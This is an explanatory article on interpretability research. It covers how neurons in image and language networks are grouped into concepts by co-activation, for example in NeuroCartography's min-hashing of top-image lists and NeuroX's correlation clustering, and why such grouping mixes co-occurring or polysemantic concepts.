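# Grouping neurons into concepts by co-activation and refining the groups

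## What is a neuron group, and why look for one?

A neuron group is a set of neurons in an artificial neural network that all respond to the same concept. A concept here is any property of the input that a person can name, such as a dog's face, a striped texture, or a piece of JavaScript. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, look for these groups partly because networks have too many neurons to examine one at a time. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, has 239,616 by the count in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Researchers also look for groups because a neuron examined alone often gives the wrong idea of what the network represents.

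The usual way to find groups is to record which inputs excite each neuron most, then group neurons that are excited by the same inputs. This takes little compute, but it predictably groups neurons for different things that tend to appear together, such as cars and roads in photographs. Some methods therefore add a refinement stage that splits these coarse groups using finer evidence, such as which part of each photograph excites each neuron.

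### Neurons and activation maps

Much of the work on neuron groups uses InceptionV1, an image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of a large labelled collection called ImageNet. Suppose someone gives it a photograph of a dog. The photograph passes through a stack of layers, and each layer contains many channels. A channel is a small pattern of weights that slides across the output of the previous layer and yields one number at each position, high where the patch underneath fits the pattern and low or zero where it doesn't. Those numbers, kept in their positions, form a two-dimensional grid: the channel's activation map for that photograph. "Neuron" will mean one such channel together with its whole map. (Usage varies. Other authors write "unit", "filter" or "feature" for the same thing.)

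*NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that groups neurons automatically. Its opening example is a pair of neurons, 460 and 483, in mixed4c, a middle layer of InceptionV1. On an image of a dog, both neurons' activation maps have high values over the face. The neurons have different weights, but a person who looked at the two maps would give them the same label.

Language models have neurons too, minus the second dimension. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, each block contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It takes the vector $h_t$ that represents the token (a word or piece of a word) at position $t$ and computes

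$$m_t = \phi(W_{\text{in}} h_t + b_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, follow the common convention and call each coordinate of $m_t$ a neuron. Such a neuron gives one number per token, so its response to a text is a row of numbers where an image neuron would give a grid.

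### Why one neuron is often the wrong unit

The dog-face pair is not unusual. The method of *Network Dissection* (2017) uses images in which every pixel is labelled with objects, parts, materials and so on, and measures how much the region where a channel fires overlaps with the region that carries a given label. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that, by this measure, up to 37 channels in a ResNet, a later type of image classifier, match the concept "airplane". For a scene-recognition network, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) lists "airplane" and "head" among the concepts that more than one channel matches. The usual threshold for a match in this line of work is an overlap of only 4%, so the 37 channels are related to airplanes, but calling them all clean airplane detectors would be an overstatement.

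Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, asked how many neurons a concept needs. For each of 682 concepts, they trained a weighted sum of all the channels in a layer to mark out the concept in a picture, and compared it with the single best channel. The weighted sum did better on average, and up to four times better for some colours. Then they kept only the channels with the largest weights and varied how many they kept. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, performance peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

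That is good evidence against using the single neuron as the unit of analysis, but weaker evidence for neuron groups. Fong and Vedaldi ranked channels by the absolute size of their weights, so a channel that indicates a concept by being inactive counts as much as one that indicates it by firing. Channels that are useful in combination also need not respond to the same thing. Sixteen channels that together locate a dog could include one for snouts, one for fur and one for grass (with a negative weight).

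A single neuron can also respond to several unrelated concepts, in which case it is called polysemantic. The standard example, from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), is neuron 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, which fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether a shared shape explained all three, Olah and colleagues generated synthetic images that excite the neuron as much as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, and they found no feature common to all three.

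Fong and Vedaldi suggest why training might produce neuron groups: a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts worth representing in a complex scene, so at least some concepts have to share channels. Olah and colleagues found what looks like an example of this sharing. Layer mixed4c contains a clean car neuron, fed by wheel features at the bottom of its window and car-window features at the top. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. They call this superposition, and think it saves neurons with little downside as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

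Polysemantic neurons are hard to group. If each neuron can join only one group, neuron 55's group will be wrong for at least some of the pictures that activate it, so some methods split such neurons or let them belong to several groups. Labelling has the same problem. *Network Dissection* allows one channel to match several concepts, but its analysis keeps only the best-matching label, so a polysemantic neuron can appear to represent a single concept.

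Researchers often deal with polysemantic neurons in language models by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that reconstructs a layer's activations using many more units than the layer has neurons, with only a few active at any moment. They hope that each of these units, called an SAE feature, will represent one concept.

Single neurons are still worth something, though. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized language model, continues a sentence with a singular or a plural verb. SAE features had looked better than neurons in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, where the neurons are already mixed together. (A hundred neurons is of course still a set, one that Arora and colleagues picked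 out by its effect on the model's answer.)

Some individual neurons also respond very selectively to one concept. Dravid and colleagues study Rosetta neurons, whose activations closely match those of a neuron in a separately trained model. They used one that responds to JavaScript to pick out the JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages. It scored 0.98 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Another neuron that fires on JavaScript but has no match in the other model scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random choice. The number of Rosetta neurons grows roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7, so a network with ten times the neurons has only three to five times as many Rosetta neurons. They therefore make up a smaller share of larger models, and the remaining neurons stay less selective.

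### Co-activation and how to measure it

Two neurons co-activate when both are strongly active on the same inputs or, in a stricter sense, at the same place within an input. To compare inputs, researchers often list each neuron's top images, meaning the $k$ images in a dataset that excite it most, and ask how much two lists share. The standard measure is Jaccard similarity, the size of the intersection of two sets divided by the size of their union:

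$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

It is 0 when the sets have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical.

Suppose a dataset has five photographs: a beagle, a collie, a pug, a husky and a teapot. Neuron A's top three are the beagle, the collie and the pug. Neuron B's top three are the collie, the pug and the husky. The two lists include four different photographs and share two of them, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. The teapot is in neither list, so it doesn't affect the result. This is useful because most neurons respond only weakly to most images. If we instead counted every photograph on which A and B agree, the teapot would count as an agreement, and adding a thousand more teapots would push the agreement close to 100%, while the Jaccard similarity would stay at 0.5.

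The same formula also measures how much two activation maps overlap, if $A$ and $B$ are the sets of positions where each map is high. Computer-vision researchers call this measure intersection over union, and the 4% threshold for matching channels to concepts applies to it.

Using only a neuron's top images ignores most of what the neuron does. Fong and Vedaldi warn that looking only at extreme responses favours cases that are easy to interpret, which may not represent the neuron's average behaviour. One alternative is to correlate two neurons' activations over every position in every input, as Dravid and colleagues do when they match neurons between models. This uses all the data but requires computing a very large table of pairs.

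### What co-activation can mean

We can't tell from a high similarity alone why two neurons fire together. They may respond to the same concept, such as dog faces. They may respond to different parts of one object. For example, a neuron for dog faces and a neuron for dog tails share many top images because most dogs have both. Or they may respond to separate things that occur together, like cars and roads.

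Neurons form a group only if they share a concept. Park and colleagues deliberately keep the cases apart. Neurons for the faces of different breeds should end up in one group, while neurons for faces and tails should end up near each other on a separate chart of related concepts. The coarse stage can't distinguish the three cases because a list of top images looks much the same in each.

Location helps with tails and roads, since a tail and a face are in different places, but it doesn't separate every pair of features. Olah and colleagues mention that a neuron for fur texture and a neuron for dogs' bodies could be highly correlated and still importantly different. Fur covers the body, so even their activation maps would probably agree. Measurement also can't determine how finely to describe a concept. A neuron for terrier faces and a neuron for poodle faces share a concept if the concept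 is "dog face", but not if it is "terrier face".

### Grouping neurons and grouping inputs

Methods that group neurons are easy to confuse with methods that group inputs, because both start from the same data. If the inputs are photographs, the data form a table with one row per photograph and one column per neuron, where each cell records how strongly that neuron responded to that photograph. Neuron groups are found by looking for similar columns. Looking for similar rows instead gives groups of photographs that the layer responds to similarly.

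*Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) groups images rather than neurons. The method runs a set of images through a network, records the activations of a whole layer, and divides each neuron's activations by its largest absolute activation so that neurons with larger raw values don't dominate. It then clusters the images with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that handles noisy data and needs few settings. Each resulting pattern is a set of images with similar activations across the layer. One example is a pattern for sulphur butterflies, which appears in two different image classifiers.

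Position gets in the way when comparing two photographs, but it is some of the best evidence available when comparing two neurons on one photograph. Bäuerle and colleagues reduce each activation map to a summary such as its maximum or mean, reasoning that an animal is an animal whether it is at the top or the bottom of the picture. Using such a summary to compare neurons would discard the evidence from position.

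### Early groupings, by hand and by machine

People can group neurons by inspecting them, but this is slow. Olah and colleagues describe families of neurons in InceptionV1. A family is a set of neurons within one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. Their main example is a family of curve detectors in layer mixed3b, each of which responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation. The same team sorted all 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers into families by hand. They regarded many of these families as categories of convenience, and they studied some neurons for only a few minutes.

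Grouping neurons by co-activation would tend to separate the members of a family in this sense, even though a person sees at once that they belong together. This happens because, when a picture of a curve slowly rotates, one detector in the family stops firing as the next one starts.

Automatic grouping is actually older than this catalogue. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, built a tool called CNNVis that draws an image network as a diagram for the people developing it. A diagram with thousands of neurons per layer is unreadable, so CNNVis clusters the neurons and shows a few representatives of each cluster. It clusters on average activation per class. For a neuron $n$ and classes $c_1, \dots, c_m$, the tool averages the neuron's activation over all training images of each class and lines up the averages in a vector:

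$$\vec{a}_n = [a_n(c_1), a_n(c_2), \dots, a_n(c_m)].$$

Neurons with similar vectors go into one cluster. The user can choose between K-means, which needs the number of clusters in advance, and MeanShift, which doesn't. Liu and colleagues averaged the activations because clustering on the separate activations for possibly millions of images would have been very slow.

The saving is large, but much of the detail is lost. Liu and colleagues' case studies used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, which leaves ten numbers to describe each neuron, one per class. A neuron for wheels and a neuron for windscreens would both score high on automobiles and trucks and low on birds, so their ten numbers could easily be nearly the same. Liu and colleagues expected the clustering to be imperfect and let users correct it with the mouse. One expert who worked with them found a colour-patch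 neuron in a cluster of mostly stripe neurons and dragged it to the colour-patch cluster.

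## How are neurons grouped by the inputs that excite them?

CNNVis described each neuron by one average per class. NeuroCartography, the 2021 system that paired the two dog-face neurons, instead keeps a list of photographs for each neuron and groups neurons whose lists overlap. This grouping ignores where in a photograph a neuron fires. Park and colleagues call it preprocessing, because a second stage later splits the groups by comparing activation maps. They ran the system on InceptionV1 with the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet.

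### From activation maps to lists of images

A neuron produces a grid of values for each photograph. NeuroCartography ranks the photographs by the largest value in each grid, so a photograph with a small dog in one corner can rank as high as a close-up. It then keeps the neuron's top $k = 200$ photographs, which is one in every 6,000, and ignores everything else, including the activation values and the order within the 200.

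NeuroCartography scores two neurons in the same layer by the Jaccard similarity of their lists of top images. Each list has 200 images, so two neurons that share $m$ of them score $m/(400-m)$. Neurons that share half their top images therefore score only 100/300, or 0.33. But even a low score can be far above chance. Two lists drawn at random from 1.2 million photographs would share 0.03 images on average, so even ten shared images are strong evidence that two neurons have something in common, though not necessarily a concept.

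Park and colleagues chose 200 as the largest $k$ that gave good clusters in a reasonable runtime. Longer lists reveal more pairs of similar neurons, because two neurons that detect the same thing can easily respond most strongly to different examples of it. Suppose two neurons both respond to something that appears in 12,000 photographs, but their rankings of those photographs are unrelated. With lists of 200, they would share about 3 images and score below 0.01. With lists of 2,000, they would share about 333 and score 0.09. But very long lists are uninformative. Any two lists of a million images out of 1.2 million must share at least 800,000, so every pair of neurons would score at least 0.67.

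### Min-hashing

NeuroCartography uses min-hashing to estimate these similarities rather than computing them directly. Min-hashing estimates the Jaccard similarity of two sets from short random signatures. Andrei Broder published the technique in 1997, and the AltaVista search engine used it to find duplicate web pages.

Shuffle all the photographs into a random order and number them from 1 upwards. A neuron's min-hash value is the lowest number on any of its top images. In symbols, if $X_i$ is the list for neuron $i$ and $h$ is the function that gives each photograph its number, then

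$$h_{\min}(X_i) = \min_{x \in X_i} h(x).$$

A second shuffle gives a second value, and so on. (Really shuffling millions of items would be slow, so programs use a hash function that assigns the numbers in a scrambled way.)

The technique works because two neurons get the same min-hash value with probability exactly equal to their Jaccard similarity. In the earlier example of five photographs, neuron A's list is the beagle, the collie and the pug, and neuron B's is the collie, the pug and the husky. The teapot is in neither list, so neither neuron can take its number. When the five are shuffled, each of the other four is equally likely to come before the other three. If the collie or the pug comes first among the four, both neurons take its number, because it is in both lists. If the beagle comes first, A takes its number and B takes the higher number of a later photograph. If the husky comes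 first, B takes its number and A takes a higher one. The values match in two of the four cases, so the probability is 2/4, which is the Jaccard similarity.

*Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of the textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets* (2014), gives the general argument. Let $x$ be the number of images in both lists and $y$ the number in exactly one. The first image in the shuffled order that appears in at least one list is in both with probability $x/(x+y)$, which is also the size of the lists' intersection divided by the size of their union.

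### Bands and buckets

One shuffle gives only a yes or no for each pair of neurons. Counting how often two neurons agree over many shuffles would give a finer measure, but it would still require comparing every neuron with every other. NeuroCartography avoids this with locality-sensitive hashing, which puts similar items in the same bucket with high probability, so a program can find them without going through all the pairs.

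For each neuron, the system computes 6,000 min-hash values and splits them into $b = 2000$ bands of $r = 3$ values each. Within a band, neurons with the same three values go into the same bucket. Two neurons join the same group if they share a bucket in at least one band.

How likely is that for two neurons whose true similarity is $s$? They agree on any one value with probability $s$, and they agree on all $r$ values of a band with probability $s^r$. They therefore fail to match in that band with probability $1 - s^r$, and they fail in all $b$ bands with probability $(1 - s^r)^b$. The chance that they share a bucket somewhere is what remains:

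$$P(\text{same bucket}) = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b.$$

Raising $r$ makes each band harder to match, while raising $b$ gives each pair more chances to match. The formula gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against $s$. Dissimilar pairs almost never match in any band, similar pairs almost always match in at least one, and the curve rises steeply in between. *Finding Similar Items* puts the steep part at roughly $s = (1/b)^{1/r}$.

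### How similar is similar enough?

With NeuroCartography's settings, the chance of a shared bucket rises steeply at a low similarity, about 0.08. The table shows this chance for several similarities. Park and colleagues don't report these figures, which come from putting $b = 2000$ and $r = 3$ into the formula.

| Jaccard similarity | Shared images out of 200 | Chance of sharing a bucket |
|---|---|---|
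| 0.02 | about 8 | 2% |
| 0.05 | about 19 | 22% |
| 0.08 | about 30 | 64% |
| 0.10 | about 36 | 86% |
| 0.20 | about 67 | nearly 100% |

At a similarity of 0.1, for example, two neurons have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching in any given band, but there are 2,000 bands. So two neurons will probably join the same group even if they share only 30 of their 200 top images. By contrast, an example in *Finding Similar Items* uses 20 bands of 5 values to find similar documents, and a pair there needs a similarity slightly above 0.5 for an even chance of matching in at least one band.

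The first stage is permissive by design. In the textbook's method, two items that share a bucket are only a candidate pair, and the program then checks whether they are similar enough. The textbook recommends a low threshold when missing a similar pair would be worse than checking a few extra ones. NeuroCartography groups candidates immediately and leaves the checking to its second stage. Permissive grouping makes sense here because the second stage only divides existing groups, so it can remove a neuron that doesn't belong but can't reunite two neurons that the first stage separated.

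Two neurons can be grouped together even if they have little in common. ImageNet has about 1,200 photographs per class. If two neurons take all their top images from the same class but rank those images in unrelated orders, they would share roughly 33 images by chance. That gives a similarity of 0.09, and the neurons would land in the same bucket more than three times out of four. They need not respond to the same part of the picture, or even to the same object, so neurons for cars can end up grouped with neurons for roads.

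Groups can also grow by chaining. If neuron A shares a bucket with B, and B shares one with C, the rule groups A with B and B with C. If each neuron belongs to only one group, all three end up together, even when A and C have no top images in common.

One observation by Park and colleagues fits this picture. Their first stage grouped InceptionV1's curve detectors, even though a single rotating curve would activate them one after another. The likely reason is that photographs rarely contain just one curve. A plate or a wheel has curves in every orientation, so it can rank highly for all the detectors at once. (The second stage separated them again.)

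### How the settings were chosen

Park and colleagues tried values of $b$ from 5 to 2,500 bands and settled on 2,000 because the clusters changed little after 1,500. This is probably because the approximate threshold given by the formula also changes little after that point. With $r = 3$, it falls from 0.58 to 0.09 between 5 and 1,500 bands, but only from 0.09 to 0.07 between 1,500 and 2,500. The exact choice of $b$ therefore seems to matter little above 1,500, but the same stability would appear in almost any dataset, so it is weak evidence that the groups are right.

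The choice of $r$ matters more. They tried values from 2 to 5, which with 2,000 bands raises the threshold from about 0.02 to about 0.22, or from 9 shared images to 72. Too low a value lets in weakly related neurons, and too high a value separates neurons that belong together. They picked 3, a "middle" value, because the example image patches in the resulting clusters looked coherent. That is reasonable for a visual exploration tool, but it means that a person's judgement of the pictures helped determine how coherent the groups are. A different network or dataset might need a different value.

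### What the hashing saves

A layer with $N$ neurons has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so doubling the neurons roughly quadruples the comparisons. *Finding Similar Items* gives the example of a million documents, which form half a trillion pairs. Comparing them all would take almost six days at a microsecond per pair. With hashing, the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of items, but, as Leskovec (2024) notes in lecture slides, some similar pairs never share a bucket and so go undetected. NeuroCartography would miss very few clearly similar pairs, about one in ten million at a similarity of 0.2.

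For a network as small as InceptionV1, however, the hashing may not save any time at this stage. Computing 6,000 min-hash values from a list of 200 images takes about 1.2 million steps per neuron, while comparing two sorted lists of 200 takes at most 400. On this rough count, comparing every pair takes fewer steps until a layer has about 6,000 neurons, and InceptionV1's widest layer has only about 1,000. Min-hashing is usually used to compress large sets, but here the signatures are thirty times longer than the lists they represent.

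Hashing would save computation in a bigger network. Gemma 2 2B's 239,616 neurons form about 29 billion pairs. If each neuron again had a list of 200 inputs, comparing all the pairs directly would take about forty times as many steps as computing the signatures.

The reported runtimes also suggest that comparing lists never took up most of the computing time. Park and colleagues used an NVIDIA DGX-1, a workstation with 8 GPUs, 80 CPU cores and 504 GB of memory, and produced everything the system needed for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in under 24 hours. The slowest step was computing every neuron's activation maps for every photograph, which they did once to find the top images and again for the second stage. Each pass took about 5 hours, and every other step took less than an hour. Any method that ranks all of ImageNet for every neuron needs the first pass, whether or not it uses hashing afterwards.

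### A chart built from the same lists

Park and colleagues also use the top images to draw their chart of related concepts, which covers the whole network. For each photograph, the system finds all the neurons that have it among their top 200, shuffles those neurons into a random order, and takes each pair of neighbours as a related pair. It then learns a vector $v_i$ for each neuron by minimising

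$$L = \sum_{(i,j) \in D} \Big( \ell(v_i \cdot v_j) + \sum_{q \in R} \big[ \ell(-v_i \cdot v_q) + \ell(-v_j \cdot v_q) \big] \Big),$$

where $D$ is the set of related pairs and $\ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$ is a penalty that shrinks as $z$ grows. The first term pulls related neurons together. The second pushes both of them away from the neurons in $R$, a fresh random sample of 10 from the same layer for each pair. An algorithm called UMAP then flattens the vectors onto a two-dimensional chart.

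The system doesn't need to sample every pair for the chart either. If it samples the pairs (a, b) and (b, c), a and c move closer together even if (a, c) is never sampled. This chaining is a risk when grouping neurons, but it suits a chart meant to show looser associations, such as between dog faces and dog tails.

Park and colleagues also found, without looking for them, a few neurons that sat far from all the others on the chart and responded to watermarks. A watermark can appear on a picture of a car, a dog or a pineapple, so watermark neurons share top images with each other but with few neurons that respond to the contents of the pictures. Co-activation works especially well for a concept like this, which doesn't regularly appear alongside any other.

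### Correlation clustering

Correlation clustering compares neurons' responses across the whole dataset, including the 99.98% that a list of top images leaves out. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) applied it to BERT and XLNet, two early transformer language models. The method is now part of NeuroX, an open-source toolkit for studying neurons in language models, described in *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023). Dalvi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the coordinates of each layer's output vector, not the MLP neurons described earlier. BERT-base has 13 layers, counting the embedding layer, with 768 coordinates each, for a total of 9,984.

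NeuroX starts from a table with one row per token and one column per neuron. It computes the Pearson correlation between every two columns, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two neurons rise and fall together, and turns it into a distance:

$$d(x,y) = 1 - |\text{corr}(x,y)|.$$

At first every neuron is its own cluster. The program repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members, a rule called average linkage. It stops when the smallest average distance exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default. At that default, two clusters merge only if the absolute correlation between their members averages at least 0.5. This makes chaining less of a problem than in NeuroCartography's first stage, because one strong link isn't enough to join two large clusters that are otherwise unrelated.

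Correlation takes weak and medium responses into account, along with their exact sizes. Two neurons might have almost the same top 200 inputs, but their correlation could be low if they behave differently on everything else. Neurons whose activations rise and fall together across ordinary inputs, but peak on different ones, would correlate well and share few top inputs. Which measure is better depends on whether a neuron's strongest responses are a fair guide to what it does.

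The formula uses the absolute value of the correlation, so a neuron that is high whenever another is low counts as similar to it. The two may carry the same information, so this is sensible for finding redundant neurons, but they don't respond to the same concept in the sense used here. To group neurons that fire together, a user can switch to $1 - \text{corr}(x,y)$.

Dalvi and colleagues were looking for redundancy. They recorded activations on about 44,000 tokens of text, clustered the neurons, kept one random neuron from each cluster, and trained classifiers for several language tasks on the neurons that remained. With a clustering threshold of 0.7, they could remove 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without losing accuracy on average. This shows that the removed neurons weren't needed for those tasks. It is much weaker evidence that each cluster represents one concept, since clusters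 can merge at that threshold with an average absolute correlation of only 0.3. With a tighter threshold of 0.3, about 95% of clusters contained neurons only from the same layer or adjacent ones. NeuroCartography couldn't have found clusters that span layers, because it compares neurons only within a layer.

Using all the data requires comparing every neuron with every other. According to the documentation of SciPy, the library NeuroX uses for the merging step, average linkage takes time and memory proportional to the square of the number of neurons. For BERT's 9,984 neurons, the correlation table has almost 100 million entries and takes about 0.8 GB at eight bytes per entry, which an ordinary laptop can handle. For Gemma 2 2B, the same table would take about 460 GB, nearly all the memory of the workstation that ran NeuroCartography. Clustering one layer at a time would avoid such a large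 table but miss the clusters that span layers.

*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) also uses Jaccard similarity, but it compares the sets of all samples in a dataset that activate each neuron, instead of short lists of top images. To reduce computation, it merges neurons that activate on exactly the same samples before comparing all pairs. The full sets include a neuron's weaker responses, but the method counts weak and strong activations the same.

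## Why does this grouping mix different concepts?

A list of top images shows which photographs excite a neuron most, but not what in those photographs excites it. If a car neuron and a road neuron both respond strongly to a photograph of a car on a road, the photograph goes on both lists, just as it would for two car neurons. Park and colleagues give cars and roads as an example of concepts that the first stage of NeuroCartography may wrongly group together.

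### A car neuron and a road neuron

Take an invented case in which a car neuron and a road neuron share 50 of their 200 top images. The two lists contain 350 different photographs, so the Jaccard similarity is 50/350, or about 0.14. With NeuroCartography's 2,000 bands of three values, the chance that the two neurons share a bucket is

$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{50}{350}\right)^3\right)^{2000} \approx 0.997.$$

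Two car neurons that also share 50 of their top images get the same score and the same 99.7% chance. A threshold above 0.14 would separate both pairs, and a threshold below it would keep both together, so no threshold gives the right answer for both. Other measures of overlap, such as the fraction of one list that is shared, have the same problem because they use the same counts.

Two neurons for the same concept can also get a lower similarity score than two neurons for different concepts. If one car neuron prefers sports cars and another prefers vans, they might share only 10 top images, which gives a similarity of 0.026 and a 3% chance of sharing a bucket. Any threshold low enough to group those two would also group a car neuron with the road neuron.

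### The photographs matter as much as the neurons

How often two neurons share top images depends on which things appear together in the dataset's images. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so we can't tell from its labels how many of its cars are on roads. COCO-Stuff labels many objects and backgrounds in each image. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, count 5,794 images with both a car and a road in the larger of the two sets they use, and 2,806 with a car but no road, so about two thirds of the images with cars also have roads.

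Suppose 1,200 photographs contain a car, 1,200 contain a road, and 800 contain both. Suppose also that the car neuron responds only to cars and the road neuron only to roads, and that their rankings are unrelated. Each neuron's top 200 is then a random sixth of its photographs, so the two lists share about 800/36, or 22, images, and the chance that the two neurons share a bucket is about one in three. If only 120 photographs contained both, the lists would share about 3 images and the chance would fall to about 0.1%. The network is the same in both cases, so running the method on different photographs could group the same neurons differently.

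Some objects in real datasets appear together much more consistently than cars and roads. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, found 2,209 COCO-Stuff images that show skis with a person and only 29 that show skis without one. But a ski neuron and a person neuron might still share few top images, because many photographs show people without skis, and these can also activate the person neuron strongly. The risk of mixing two concepts is greatest when each rarely appears without the other.

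Such pairings can also surprise the people who build these tools. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes ConceptEvo, a system that tracks how neurons' concepts change as a network trains. Its team overlaps with NeuroCartography's. When the researchers looked for the changes that mattered most to the class "bow tie", they found many neurons that had come to respond to hands, necks and faces. They then checked the photographs and found that over 70% showed a person wearing the bow tie.

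The dataset can also change the neurons themselves. A network trained on images where skis nearly always appear with people may learn to use people as evidence of skis. Singh and colleagues picked the 20 COCO-Stuff categories that seemed to depend most on context and tested an ordinary classifier on them. Its mean average precision, a score on which 100 is perfect, was 66.2 when the usual context was present and 24.5 when it was absent. Kim and colleagues rebuilt the experiment from scratch and got 65.0 and 23.9. Part of this gap probably comes from the measure, since average precision tends to fall when there are fewer correct images to find, and the test set has only 9 images of skis without a person, compared with 984 with one. But if a "car neuron" has learned to respond partly to roads, grouping it with a road neuron is partly justified, and the label "car" is wrong.

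### Would longer lists help?

Longer lists help in principle, but only up to a point. The table shows the expected similarities for lists of different lengths. The calculation still assumes 1,200 photographs of cars and 1,200 of roads, with 800 in common, and adds a second car neuron that responds to the same cars in an unrelated order. Where a list is longer than 1,200, the calculation fills the remaining places with random photographs from ImageNet's 1.2 million.

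| Images per list | Two car neurons | Car neuron and road neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 600 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 1,200 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2,400 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The two kinds of pair are easiest to tell apart when the length of each list exactly matches the number of photographs that contain the concept. With lists of 1,200 photographs, any threshold between 0.5 and 1 would separate the cars from the road. But the method uses the same $k$ for every neuron, and some concepts appear in many more photographs than others. Nobody knows the right length for a neuron before knowing what it responds to.

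Two real car neurons rarely respond to exactly the same photographs, so even lists of the ideal length wouldn't give them a similarity of 1. If a list is too long, its extra places would go to whatever looks most like a car, or to whatever else excites the neuron, rather than to random photographs.

Lengthening the lists without changing the other settings would make the mixing worse. With 200 images per list, NeuroCartography's hashing puts the car and road neurons in the same bucket only a third of the time. With 600, their similarity is 0.20, and they land in the same bucket almost every time.

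### Chains

With chaining, one wrong link can put unrelated neurons in the same group. Suppose the road neuron shares 50 top images with the car neuron and another 50 with the desert neuron, because the dataset has many photographs of desert roads. The car and desert neurons share none. Each link has a 99.7% chance of forming, so both will almost certainly form and put the car and desert neurons in the same group.

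Park and colleagues state their rule only for pairs of neurons and don't say what happens when the resulting groups overlap, so it is unclear whether NeuroCartography then merges all three neurons into one group. Each neuron seems to end up in a single group, since pointing at a neuron in their interface highlights the one cluster it belongs to. If the first stage also allows only one group per neuron, merging is the simplest way to follow the rule, but a program could instead put the road neuron in the first group it matches.

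If the method does merge chains, a few links could join many neurons into one group. A layer of 500 neurons has 124,750 pairs. If 500 of those pairs were linked at random, an average of two links per neuron, about 80% of the layer would be connected into one group. Real links would join fewer neurons, because they mostly fall between neurons that are already related, such as those for wheels, windscreens and whole cars. Most other pairs share almost no top images, so they have almost no chance of being linked.

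Single linkage treats everything connected by a chain as one group. NeuroX offers it as an option but defaults to average linkage, which would keep the desert neuron out if its average similarity to the other two were too low.

### Neurons that respond to several concepts

A polysemantic neuron can create a chain even if no image in the dataset contains both of its concepts. The top 200 images for neuron 55 of layer mixed4e, which fires for both cats and cars, might be 100 photographs of cats and 100 of cars. If it shares 50 of the cat photographs with a cat neuron and 50 of the car photographs with a car neuron, it will almost certainly link to both. Merging the chain would then put cats and cars in one group.

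A better choice of photographs might separate cars from roads, but it wouldn't separate concepts that are linked because the same neuron responds to both. This problem may be worst for the least related concepts. If Olah and colleagues are right that neurons mostly combine things that rarely appear in the same picture, polysemantic neurons tend to link concepts that co-activation would otherwise keep apart.

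A weaker second concept can cause the opposite error. If cars filled only 20 of the neuron's 200 places, and a car neuron had all 20 on its list, the two neurons would have about a 25% chance of being linked, so the method would usually miss that the first neuron responds to cars. Park and colleagues acknowledge that NeuroCartography can't split a polysemantic neuron and assign each part to its own group. *NeurFlow* (2025) clusters each neuron's separate concepts instead of whole neurons.

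### Relatedness, with identity as one case

Two neurons can share top images for reasons other than responding to the same concept. The overlap therefore measures how related the neurons are, which is a problem for grouping only because each group is supposed to contain a single concept.

NeuroCartography's chart of concepts uses the same lists to answer the question they are better suited to. Its vectors come from pulling related pairs together and pushing random pairs apart, a technique known as negative sampling. Suppose the system draws neurons $i$ and $j$ as a related pair $c_{ij}$ times and as a random pair $n_{ij}$ times. The part of the objective that involves both of them is smallest when

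$$v_i \cdot v_j = \log \frac{c_{ij}}{n_{ij}}.$$

Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the formula, which is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every pair. A pair drawn 20 times as related and 5 times at random gets a value of $\log 4$, or about 1.4, and a pair drawn equally often both ways gets 0. These values measure relatedness on a scale with no cut-off, so a car neuron can be near a road neuron without any decision about whether they represent the same concept.

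The chart also gives more weight to photographs that fewer neurons list, whereas Jaccard similarity counts all shared photographs equally. The system shuffles the $m$ neurons that list a photograph and pairs up neighbours, so any two of them become a pair with probability $2/m$. A photograph that only two neurons list always counts towards that pair, while one that 40 neurons list counts towards a given pair only one time in 20.

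A polysemantic neuron also does less harm here because it doesn't force the groups it co-activates with to merge. ConceptEvo, which builds its vectors in nearly the same way, predicts that such a neuron will settle somewhere between those groups.

One of Park and colleagues' own examples shows that a neuron can be more closely related to neurons for other concepts than to neurons for its own. Most neurons in NeuroCartography's finished group for dog faces are close together on the chart, but neuron 734 in mixed4e is well away from the rest, among neurons that Park and colleagues labelled "furry body" and "furry head".

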